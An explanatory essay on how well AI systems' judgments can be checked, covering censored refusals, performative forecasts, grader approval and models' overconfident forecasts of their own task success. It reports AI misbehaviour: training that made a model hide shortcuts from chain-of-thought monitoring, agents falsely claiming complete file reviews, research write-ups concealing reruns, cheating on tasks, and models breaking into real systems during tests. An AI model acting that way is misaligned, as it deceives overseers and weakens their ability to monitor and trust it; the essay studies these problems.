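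A language model that refuses some requests creates the same problem for itself. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and estimates the chance that each is harmful, meaning that the user intends to do harm with the answer. It rates 800 of them at 2% and answers them, and the developer later finds that 16 were harmful, which is exactly 2%. It rates the other 200 at 40% and refuses them, and nobody looks into them any further. Here are two possibilities for the 200 refusals:

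| | If 5% were harmful | If 60% were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests among the 800 answered | 16 | 16 |
| Harmful requests among the 200 refused | 10 | 120 |
| Harmless requests refused | 190 | 80 |
| ECE over all 1,000 requests | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| AUROC over all 1,000 requests | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The developer sees only the first row, where the model looks perfectly calibrated, but the model may be refusing 190 harmless users or underestimating a serious threat. The developer also can't tell whether the model is good at recognising harmful requests (AUROC 0.89) or only a little better than guessing (0.59).

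More data on answered requests would not help, because it would still leave out the refused ones. Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving extra weight to the cases that most resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such methods often fail with selective labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that there may be no similar cases to give extra weight to, since the model answered none of the requests it had rated at 40%. When decision-makers also use unrecorded information, such as how a defendant behaves in court, even cases that look identical in the records may differ.

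Checking a random sample works much better. If people investigated 50 of the 200 refusals, they would expect to find two or three harmful requests in one scenario and about 30 in the other. The sample has to be random. Refusals that users complained about would again be a selected group, since people planning a crime may be less likely to complain. The check also depends on investigators being able to find out what a user intended, which a written request may not reveal.

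### Questions that no agreed fact settles

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant whether it would be wrong to read an employee's private messages, and the assistant says it is 85% sure that it would be. If the manager reads them anyway, two colleagues may agree about what the messages contained, why the manager read them and how the employee reacted, and still disagree about whether reading them was wrong. Without an agreed way to mark such judgments right or wrong, nobody can check whether the assistant is right about 85% of the time when it says it is 85% sure.

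This is a problem even if there are moral facts, because philosophers who believe in them have no way to measure them that their opponents would accept, as forecasters accept the reading on a rain gauge.

Some moral disagreements depend on ordinary facts. If two people disagree about whether a drug trial was wrong only because they disagree about how dangerous the drug was, feedback about the drug would help.

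People who want to train or test a model on moral questions often substitute a question whose answer can be checked. The assistant could predict what share of a thousand reviewers would call the manager's action wrong, and a survey would show how close it came. With enough surveys, it could become very well calibrated about reviewers' opinions. But most of the reviewers could be mistaken, and then a well-calibrated prediction of their answers would be a poor guide to whether the action was wrong.

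*Judging facts, judging norms* argues that people who build AI systems often neglect the difference between factual judgments and normative ones, meaning judgments about what is acceptable. For example, some courts making bail and sentencing decisions use models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Reoffending is at least partly observable, but whether a 30% chance of it justifies keeping someone in jail is a normative question. According to the paper, developers train models on factual labels and seem to assume that this adequately prepares the models to make normative judgments.

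No amount of time or data can supply an outcome here. People can sometimes agree on a procedure that will count as settling the matter, such as a company panel that rules on breaches of privacy. The assistant could then become calibrated about the panel's rulings, but anyone who thinks the panel is too lenient will still want to know whether a breach really occurred.

### Judgments that change the outcome

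Many forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of rain, affect what they forecast. Machine-learning researchers call these forecasts performative. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this effect made accurate economic forecasts impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Similarly, a prediction that a road will be busy can turn out wrong because drivers hear it and avoid the road.

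Morgenstern was too pessimistic about calibration. Suppose an AI system announces a probability *p* that a company's server will fail overnight. Such servers fail 60% of the time if left alone, but engineers do more work when *p* is higher, which reduces the failure rate to 0.6 × (1 − *p*).

If the system announces the original risk of 60%, only 24% of the servers will fail, and the system will look badly overconfident about failures. But if it announces 37.5%, 37.5% will fail, since 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that such a self-consistent prediction exists under general conditions, mainly that the outcome varies continuously with the prediction.

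*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such predictions. A learning algorithm makes predictions and adjusts after each outcome. With enough observations, its predictions become approximately calibrated, both overall and within many groups of cases, even if outcomes jump abruptly as the predictions change. The algorithm doesn't need an advance model of how people will respond, but it does need data on the outcomes, so the result doesn't help with censored feedback.

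Calibration can still lead to worse outcomes. More servers fail when the system announces 37.5% than when it announces 60%, so a company that trained the system to be calibrated would get weaker warnings and more failures. Perdomo also proves that calibrated predictions can be useless for telling cases apart. Suppose students told they have a 50% chance of passing an exam pass half the time, while students told 100% always pass. Telling everyone 50% is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish those who pass from those who fail, and telling everyone 100% would have been perfectly accurate.

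The company would probably rather know how likely a server is to fail if nobody does anything. It often can't learn this from its records, because a warning that prevented a failure looks the same as a false alarm. Suppose the system warns 100 times that a server has an 80% chance of failing, engineers respond to each warning, and five servers fail. Perhaps 80 would have failed and the engineers saved 75 of them, or perhaps only five were ever going to fail and the other 95 needed no work.

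*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that many systems, such as those that monitor patients in intensive care, exist to prompt actions that will make their own predictions false. It warns that simply retraining such a system on the resulting data can introduce a bias. If the engineers in the server example really did save 75 machines, a retrained system would assign a 5% risk to the same warning signs, so it would stop giving the warnings and the failures would return.

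The company could distinguish the two explanations by withholding a random half of the warnings. Of the 50 servers whose warnings were withheld, about 40 would fail if the warnings were right, and two or three if they were false alarms. The same method would have exposed the mistake of the physician in Kahneman and Klein's story, who predicted typhoid and then spread it with his unwashed hands. If he had not touched the tongues of a random half of his patients, he would have noticed that those patients were much healthier. Withholding warnings would usually be unacceptable if they were about dying patients, though for servers it is only expensive.

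### Subjects that change too quickly

Meteorologists can learn from last year's forecasts because rain still forms in the same way this year. AI models change much faster, so feedback on one model may not apply to the next. On 13 October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the safety of a new model. By 18 November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had dropped Argon from his comparison, listing the Gemini 4 models as Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen.

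Suppose a model predicts that it will cheat on 5% of the programming tasks users give it over the next six months. If its developer replaces it after six weeks, most of those tasks will go to a different model. Users' experience with the new model can't show whether the old one's prediction was right, because the new model may cheat more or less often.

The developer could keep testing a copy of the old model to score predictions about it, but by then the developer would mostly want to know about the new model. Whether the old model's record is still relevant depends on how much has changed. The model making the predictions may have changed too. When a model predicts its own conduct, the same round of training can alter both the conduct and the predictions.

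Fast tests are the most practical remedy for slow feedback. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by a company that tests AI models, gives separate results for each new release and contained 78 model reports by November 2026. One of its tests measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon's average over 25 scenarios was 8.0%. A model's prediction of its own score on such a test could be checked within days. Predictions about its effects over several years would take years to check, and the longer the wait, the less likely it is that anyone still uses the model.

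### Approval in place of the fact

A judge may also receive plenty of quick feedback that measures something other than whether its judgments are correct. When a model writes a long report, the developer may not know whether the report's claims are true and may ask a person or another model to grade it. The reward then depends on what the grader believes.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 70 of them are true. The grader accepts 90 answers, made up of 68 true ones and 22 of the 30 false ones, because the false ones were well written. On this record the model is perfectly calibrated, since 90% is an accurate estimate of the chance that the grader accepts an answer. Training on the record would not push the model's stated confidence toward 70%.

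Random mistakes by the grader would do less damage. If the grader marked one answer in ten wrongly at random, 66 of the 100 answers would pass on average, and a developer who knew the error rate could work back to the true figure of 70. Random mistakes also wouldn't let the model raise its score by being more persuasive. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that researchers often assume a substitute measure differs from the real one only by random noise. It gives the example of arrests, whose differences from actual offending aren't purely random.

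Google described a case where training on a substitute measure made a model's written reasoning less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

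*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who measured progress by counting the telltale words would have reported an improvement while the problem was getting worse.

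This was one small run, but in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. This doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, because training can make certain words less common without any such intention.

Similar accidents have happened outside Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's written reasoning to the reward. (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for the written reasoning.) The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. The consequences may not always be serious. After OpenAI had a similar accident, it presented evidence that people could still monitor its models'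 reasoning. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

More grading by the same grader can make the problem worse, since it gives the model more chances to learn what the grader misses. A developer can instead check a random sample of answers against the facts, where someone can establish them. In the example above, a careful check of 50 answers would find about 35 true ones, not the 45 expected from the grader's record.

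### What time, data and random checks can repair

| Problem | More time | More data of the same kind | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late outcome | Yes | Only after the delay | No |
| Rare outcome | Only if cases accumulate | Yes, in very large amounts | Only if there are very many |
| Censored outcome | No | No | Yes, if investigators can establish the facts |
| No agreed fact | No | No | No |
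| Judgment changes the outcome | No | No | Yes, by withholding some judgments |
| Thing judged changes | No, usually worse | Only if it arrives quickly | Only for the version checked |
| Grader's approval | No | No, sometimes worse | Yes, if the checker knows more than the grader |

These repairs are harder to apply when a judgment has several of these problems. Suppose a model refuses requests it suspects could help someone make a biological weapon, and one refused request in 10,000 comes from a person who would really try. Checking a random sample of refusals corrects for the censoring, but a sample of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of including even one such person. The developer would almost certainly find none, whether the true rate was one in 10,000 or zero. By the 3/*n* rule, investigators would have to check about 30,000 refusals and find no such person to be 95% confident that the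 rate was below one in 10,000.

Investigators reviewing a model's warnings would have to decide whether each person was dangerous, usually from a few messages. If they can't find out what the person went on to do, their verdicts are judgments rather than observed outcomes, and a model that learns from them may become calibrated about what investigators suspect. Waiting to see whether anyone is arrested would give better evidence in a few cases, but it could take years, and an arrest may happen only because the model's warning led the police to look.

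## A model's forecast of whether it will complete a task

A model's forecast of whether it will complete a programming task is easy to check, because tests show the result within minutes, even when the model expected to fail. Few other judgments by AI systems could get so much feedback, so this one is a useful comparison for those that get little or none.

Models may not have learned to forecast their own success, even though outcomes are available to learn from. Developers have mostly used test results to train models to pass tests, which is a different skill from predicting whether they will pass.

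### Forecasts before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They warned the models that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

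Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each increase in capability.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, studied the same question in newer models, using longer tasks that an agent completes by running commands on a computer. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, was 13 points overconfident on a set of 100 tasks and 15 points on a harder set of 89. Qwen3.5-9B, small enough to run on a consumer device, was 38 and 41 points overconfident. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

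GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each forecast an 88% chance of completing the same task. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model may be estimating how hard the task looks in general rather than how hard it is for itself.

### Nine contracts with failures shown

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a correct submission and lost $1 for an incorrect one. It stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned whether its code had worked. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation. They also told the model in the prompt to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

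The researchers wanted each model to be able to solve exactly half of the contracts, so they drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The experiment included all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

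By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of its chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts had hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose.

Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling good contracts from bad ones. It had some of that ability from the start, but a model earns money from the ability only if it turns some work down. For example, a model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 2.5 cents per contract, while a model with the same AUROC could accept 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones and earn 20 cents.

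Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions matched their forecasts. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them otherwise, so the poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate probabilities. This is also evidence that the stated probabilities reflect estimates the models acted on, because a model that ignored them, or made them up after deciding, would be unlikely to follow a threshold so closely.

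With nine contracts, a model has at most eight outcomes to learn from before its last forecast. If its true success rate is 50%, the rate observed over eight attempts will typically differ from that by about 18 points through chance, so a model that started at 80% had some reason not to drop all the way to 50%. Barely changing the forecast is harder to justify. Niu and Harvey's inflation forecasters also changed little after ten outcomes, so this resistance is not unique to language models.

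A model also got no feedback on the contracts it declined. This hardly matters for a model that accepts nearly every contract, but a model that became too cautious would have seen no evidence that it was declining too many.

### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in software projects. Ten models could run up to 70 commands per task and estimated their chance of success after each command. The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models became more familiar with a task.

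All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would eventually complete, so their discrimination improved at first. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and their discrimination eventually fell below its starting level. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

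Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks, which on average required changing 107 lines across about four files. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy, which could read files but couldn't run the tests, estimated the chance of success.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
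| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score from always stating the actual rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last row is calculated from the success rates alone. Always forecasting 35%, for instance, gives a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. None of the models' estimates scored as well as this constant, which requires knowing the overall success rate but nothing about the individual tasks.

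Seeing the finished work seemed to make the estimates slightly less informative. For all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, although the differences were small (the largest was Claude's, 0.64 against 0.55) and could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident. Before one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success, with the caveat that the solution depended on a browser setting whose exact name it could not look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the code, which failed.

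In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, estimates made partway through the work behaved differently from those in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, passing the actual success rate of 27%. But its confidence fell more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A model's average confidence can therefore move closer to the actual success rate while the model gets worse at telling successes from failures. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also had a separate copy of the model judge the unfinished work, which may have made missing pieces look like mistakes.

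Newer models make similar errors after finishing their work. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their final scores on a programming benchmark by 20 percentage points on average, with little relation between their predicted and actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs where it scored below 50%.

In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models worked on long engineering tasks with some test cases available and others hidden. Each model then read the record of its own run and forecast its score on the hidden cases. On average, every model overestimated its score, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). Where the available and hidden cases differed by design, the models predicted only 27% of the drop in score between them, although the prompt had drawn attention to the difference. Because the models forecast a score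 rather than their chance of success, these results show overestimation but do not directly measure calibration.

The problem also appears outside programming. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks for agents that control a physical or simulated body. Before starting, the models predicted near-complete success. Their judgments afterwards were more accurate but also more confident, and the models still generally overestimated how much they had done.

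*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. That might explain why confidence rises during the work, but probably not all of the overconfidence. In a test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini estimate the chance of success for their own code and each other's. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own code, while Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's code. Both models were overconfident about both sets of code.

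### Correcting estimates with known outcomes

Kaddour and colleagues tried two ways of improving the estimates. One was to tell the reviewing copy to look for bugs before it gave a probability. The other was Platt scaling, which uses known outcomes to convert stated probabilities into more accurate ones. In its basic form, it replaces a stated probability *s* with

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that make the results fit the known outcomes best.

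Looking for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01. The search lowered the model's estimates by 11 points on tasks it passed and 12 points on tasks it failed, so it made the model more pessimistic without helping it recognise failures.

The error of 0.01 probably makes Platt scaling look better than it is. Luck alone typically moves the success rate over 100 tasks by about five percentage points, so such a small error suggests that Kaddour and colleagues fitted the curve to the same tasks they scored it on. The error would presumably be a little larger on new tasks, though still far below 0.30.

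The corrected estimates are also not very informative. As long as *b* is positive, the formula keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC remains at 0.58. Because discrimination is so low, the best curve is nearly flat and moves almost every estimate close to 35%. These estimates are calibrated, but a developer could get much the same result by ignoring them and looking up the model's success rate.

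Platt scaling fixes nearly all of the miscalibration, but it requires known outcomes. Without knowing which tasks had succeeded, Kaddour and colleagues could not have told whether to change an average estimate of 73% to 35% or to 90%. The instruction to look for bugs needs no outcomes, so a developer could also give it to a model that was estimating the risks of its own release. But a prompt that lowers every estimate by about 11 points would make a well-calibrated model underconfident, and the developer would need outcomes to tell whether the model was well calibrated or overconfident to begin with.

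Looking for bugs did seem to help the other two models somewhat in telling failed tasks from successful ones. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed tasks and 8 on successful ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's results were similar. With only 22 to 27 successes per model, neither result was statistically significant.

Past outcomes can be used to correct a model's average confidence, and comparing each new task with similar past ones can also help predict which tasks it will complete. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from a bank of past episodes with known results. On AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC, which measures how well the estimates rank successes above failures, rose from 0.628 with a hundred episodes in the bank to 0.810 with all of them. Platt scaling could not have achieved this, because it doesn't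 change the order of the estimates. AUROC was still rising when the episodes ran out.

### Training on correctness alone

Developers have trained many language models on huge numbers of outcomes by rewarding answers that pass a test. Such a reward gives a model no reason to express doubt, as the earlier discussion of scoring rules showed, which helps explain why these models are still overconfident.

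Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers. The model's average confidence on a mathematics contest rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its expected calibration error (ECE), counting only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The training therefore made the model more overconfident, but most of the overconfidence was there beforehand. Some of that existing overconfidence may have come from similar training earlier.

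Ma and colleagues argue that such training, without a term that preserves variety, favours putting all the probability on a single correct response. This does no harm on the training question. On a slightly different question, however, the model's probabilities may hardly change while the correct answer changes completely, and the model will then be nearly certain of a wrong answer.

Adding a calibration term to the reward can reduce a model's accuracy. A model's more confident responses also tend to be more accurate, so training that favours correct responses tends to raise confidence. If the model is overconfident, the calibration term lowers confidence and so works against that training. Ma and colleagues avoid this conflict by having the model write its confidence after its answer and rewarding the two separately. They reward the answer for being correct and the confidence for matching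 the model's accuracy, measured partly by the share of several attempts at the same question that were correct. This reduced Qwen3-8B's average expected calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 on five sets of mathematics problems, while accuracy was as high as with a reward for correctness alone.

These experiments concern a model's confidence in an answer it has just given, not its forecast about a long task, but they show why having many outcomes may not be enough to produce calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes overconfidence to right-or-wrong scoring, and it lists a model's misjudgment of its own competence as one of four kinds of miscalibration.

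### Rewarding each step's forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to forecast the final result of a long task at every step along the way. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and the main tests took place in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The training worked as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step it writes an action and a number from 0 to 100, which is its confidence that the current attempt will succeed.
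2. When an attempt ends, all its steps get the same label *Y*, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction. This is 1 minus the squared error in the Brier score, so higher is better.
4. The training algorithm compares each step's reward with the average over the six attempts, and also gives credit to steps in attempts that succeeded. It then makes the better steps more likely in future.

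If the true chance of success is 20%, an agent earns 0.75 on average by stating 50%, 0.80 by stating 0%, and 0.84 by stating 20%. Nobody has to judge whether each of the agent's actions was right, which would be difficult in a task with many possible solutions.

Hathidara tried four versions, each with a small extra term to spread out the agent's confidence. The simplest was 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), which is largest at 50%. With this term, the reward is no longer proper. For example, if the true chance of success is 5.7%, the agent does best by stating about 18%.

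Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version. A control agent rewarded for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for accuracy, did not improve. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20% after training.

As Hathidara points out, much of the fall in ECE came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Although 20% of attempts succeeded, they contained only 5.7% of all steps because failed attempts were about four times as long. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so they improved little, if at all, on a constant forecast.

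The first three steps provide better evidence, because the length of an attempt is not yet much help in predicting its outcome. On these steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then tested whether the trained agents had learned to recognise hard tasks or bad attempts. If a household task is easy, all six attempts may succeed, so an agent that recognises easy tasks can get a good AUROC even if its confidence doesn't reflect how a particular attempt is going. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes this advantage. On that comparison, the trained agents did no better than the untrained one in ALFWorld. Their improvement came mainly from recognising sooner which tasks the agent would fail. In a probe of 64 tasks, the untrained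 agent always gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step.

In a second environment, TextWorld, the agent did become better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but only in the early steps. A developer could therefore use these forecasts to choose which tasks to give an agent, but they are less reliable for deciding when to stop an attempt that is going wrong. Hathidara suggests that learning to judge attempts may require training that contrasts attempts at the same task.

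### Learning when to delegate

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between answering a question and passing it to a stronger system. To find out which questions a model could answer, they had it try each one five times. They counted the model as able to answer an open-ended mathematics question if it was correct at least once, and a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier, if it was correct at least three times.

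The training can change what the model can do, so a forecast that was right beforehand may be wrong afterwards. Yang and colleagues therefore tested every model again after training. When they trained six models to imitate the correct choices, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for making the correct choice, left performance at about 100% of the original level.

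Reinforcement learning also usually produced better choices. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both kinds of choice count equally. Averages can mislead, as they did for one imitation method, which trained the model on explanations from a stronger model. The trained model chose to answer 82.4% of the questions and could answer 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were correct, fewer than if it had always chosen to answer.

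The models in this study made a yes-or-no choice without giving probabilities, so the results measure discrimination, not calibration. With a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, a model should choose to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being able to, and it gains no reward by distinguishing 55% from 95%. Yang and colleagues found that the models' skill at making this choice carried over to some other datasets. A developer who wanted probabilities would need a proper scoring rule like Hathidara's.

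### Open-ended research

Success is harder to measure in research than in programming. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips (GPUs) to invent a new way of training models. The target was to match the improvement that human researchers had recently achieved with a method the models had never seen. Sol's method reached 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

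Both models' write-ups made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. The models had also rerun nearly identical experiments, which lets random variation make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and neither model fully matched the method's results. Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing the method, but its output did not acknowledge building on earlier work.

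These write-ups are not straightforward evidence of overconfidence. The models gave no probabilities, and their transcripts show that Sol and Fable 5 recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. A model with a fairly accurate idea of how well it did can still write a misleading report, and better calibration would not fix that.

Misleading reports are common even when the facts are easy to check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) tested agents that were asked to review sets of files, comparing their final reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the unread files, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report.

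A research project also raises questions that no test can settle, such as whether a result is new enough to publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on each of two research questions from unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors firmly rejected both results. One recurring failure was misjudging what is good enough to publish. The authors' verdicts are useful feedback, but other experts might have disagreed.

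Collecting enough outcomes is also difficult. A hundred projects the size of Epoch AI's test would take 300,000 GPU-hours for one model, and people would have to check every write-up. Barkan and colleagues collected more than a thousand outcomes per model on a laptop, and each experimental run took half an hour or less.

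## A model's judgment of its dangerous capabilities and of the risk of releasing it

Epoch AI's research test was expensive to repeat, but each run produced a score. A prediction about whether releasing a model will lead to a catastrophe may never be scored, but it depends on several smaller predictions, some of which are easy to check.

Suppose a developer worries that someone will use a new model to cause mass deaths. That requires five things:

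| What must be true | What people could observe | How soon | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do the dangerous step | Whether it passes a test of that step | Minutes for hacking, weeks for laboratory work | Thousands of times for hacking, seldom for laboratory work |
| It helps a real person more than other tools do | How people with the model do compared with people without it | Weeks or months | Once per trial, and trials are expensive |
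| Safeguards would fail | Whether testers or users get past them | Hours for testers, possibly never for users | Often for testers |
| Someone tries | Attempts that somebody detects | Months, or never | Rarely |
| The attempt causes severe harm | The disaster itself | Possibly years | Too rarely to measure a frequency |

The risk is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on everything above it in the table being true. The condition matters because safeguards that stop 99% of curious teenagers may stop a much smaller share of the people who could carry out an attack.

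Here is the calculation for one year after a release, with invented numbers:

| | Best estimate | Range the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the dangerous step | 50% | 45–55% |
| It helps more than other tools do | 40% | 30–50% |
| Safeguards would fail | 10% | 8–12% |
| Someone tries | 5% | 0.5–50% |
| The attempt causes severe harm | 2% | 1–4% |
| All five | 0.002% | 0.00005–0.07% |

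The best estimate is 1 in 50,000, but the top of the range is about 1,200 times the bottom. Knowing the model's ability, its advantage over other tools and its safeguards exactly would only narrow the range to a factor of 400. Knowing exactly how likely someone was to try would alone narrow it to a factor of 12. A model could therefore be very well calibrated about its test results and still give a nearly worthless estimate of the risk of releasing it.

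A single probability can also be small enough to show that the risk is low, because the product can't exceed any of its factors. If there is at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that the model can do the dangerous step, the risk from this route is also at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the other probabilities are. But this argument requires someone to show that the model lacks the ability.

### Hacking and pathogens

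Success at hacking is usually easy to recognise, because an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) either gives the attacker control of the target computer or doesn't. A developer can set up copies of vulnerable software, ask a model how likely it is to break into each, and let it try thousands of times. These tests are harmless if the copies are properly isolated, but Claude models have broken into real systems during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake.

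Success in a test doesn't show how much damage an exploit would do to a company whose staff watch for intruders. But the later steps in the chain also get more feedback for hacking than for pathogens, because criminals break into computers every day and many victims notice.

Testing a model by letting it help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be unacceptable, so researchers use substitutes. The cheapest are written questions. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on a hard test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

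A laboratory trial is a closer stand-in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes one run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the materials and minimal instructions. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. Active Site randomly assigned some participants to use the internet alone and others to use the internet plus several language models from the summer of 2025. Some of these models had their biological safeguards removed for the experiment.

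Of the participants who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models. The difference was not statistically significant. So although the models scored high on written questions, they did not give novices a large advantage in the lab.

The percentages fit five successes among 76 people and four among 77, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. If the models had doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a group of 77 people using them would still have had four or fewer successes about 11% of the time. The trial also can't show how much help a trained biologist would get from the models, or how much anyone would get from later ones.

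Later models may help more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Uplift is the extra success people have because of a model. An eight-week trial is quick by medical standards, but a developer may release a new model before anyone has analysed the results for the old one.

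### What a failed test shows

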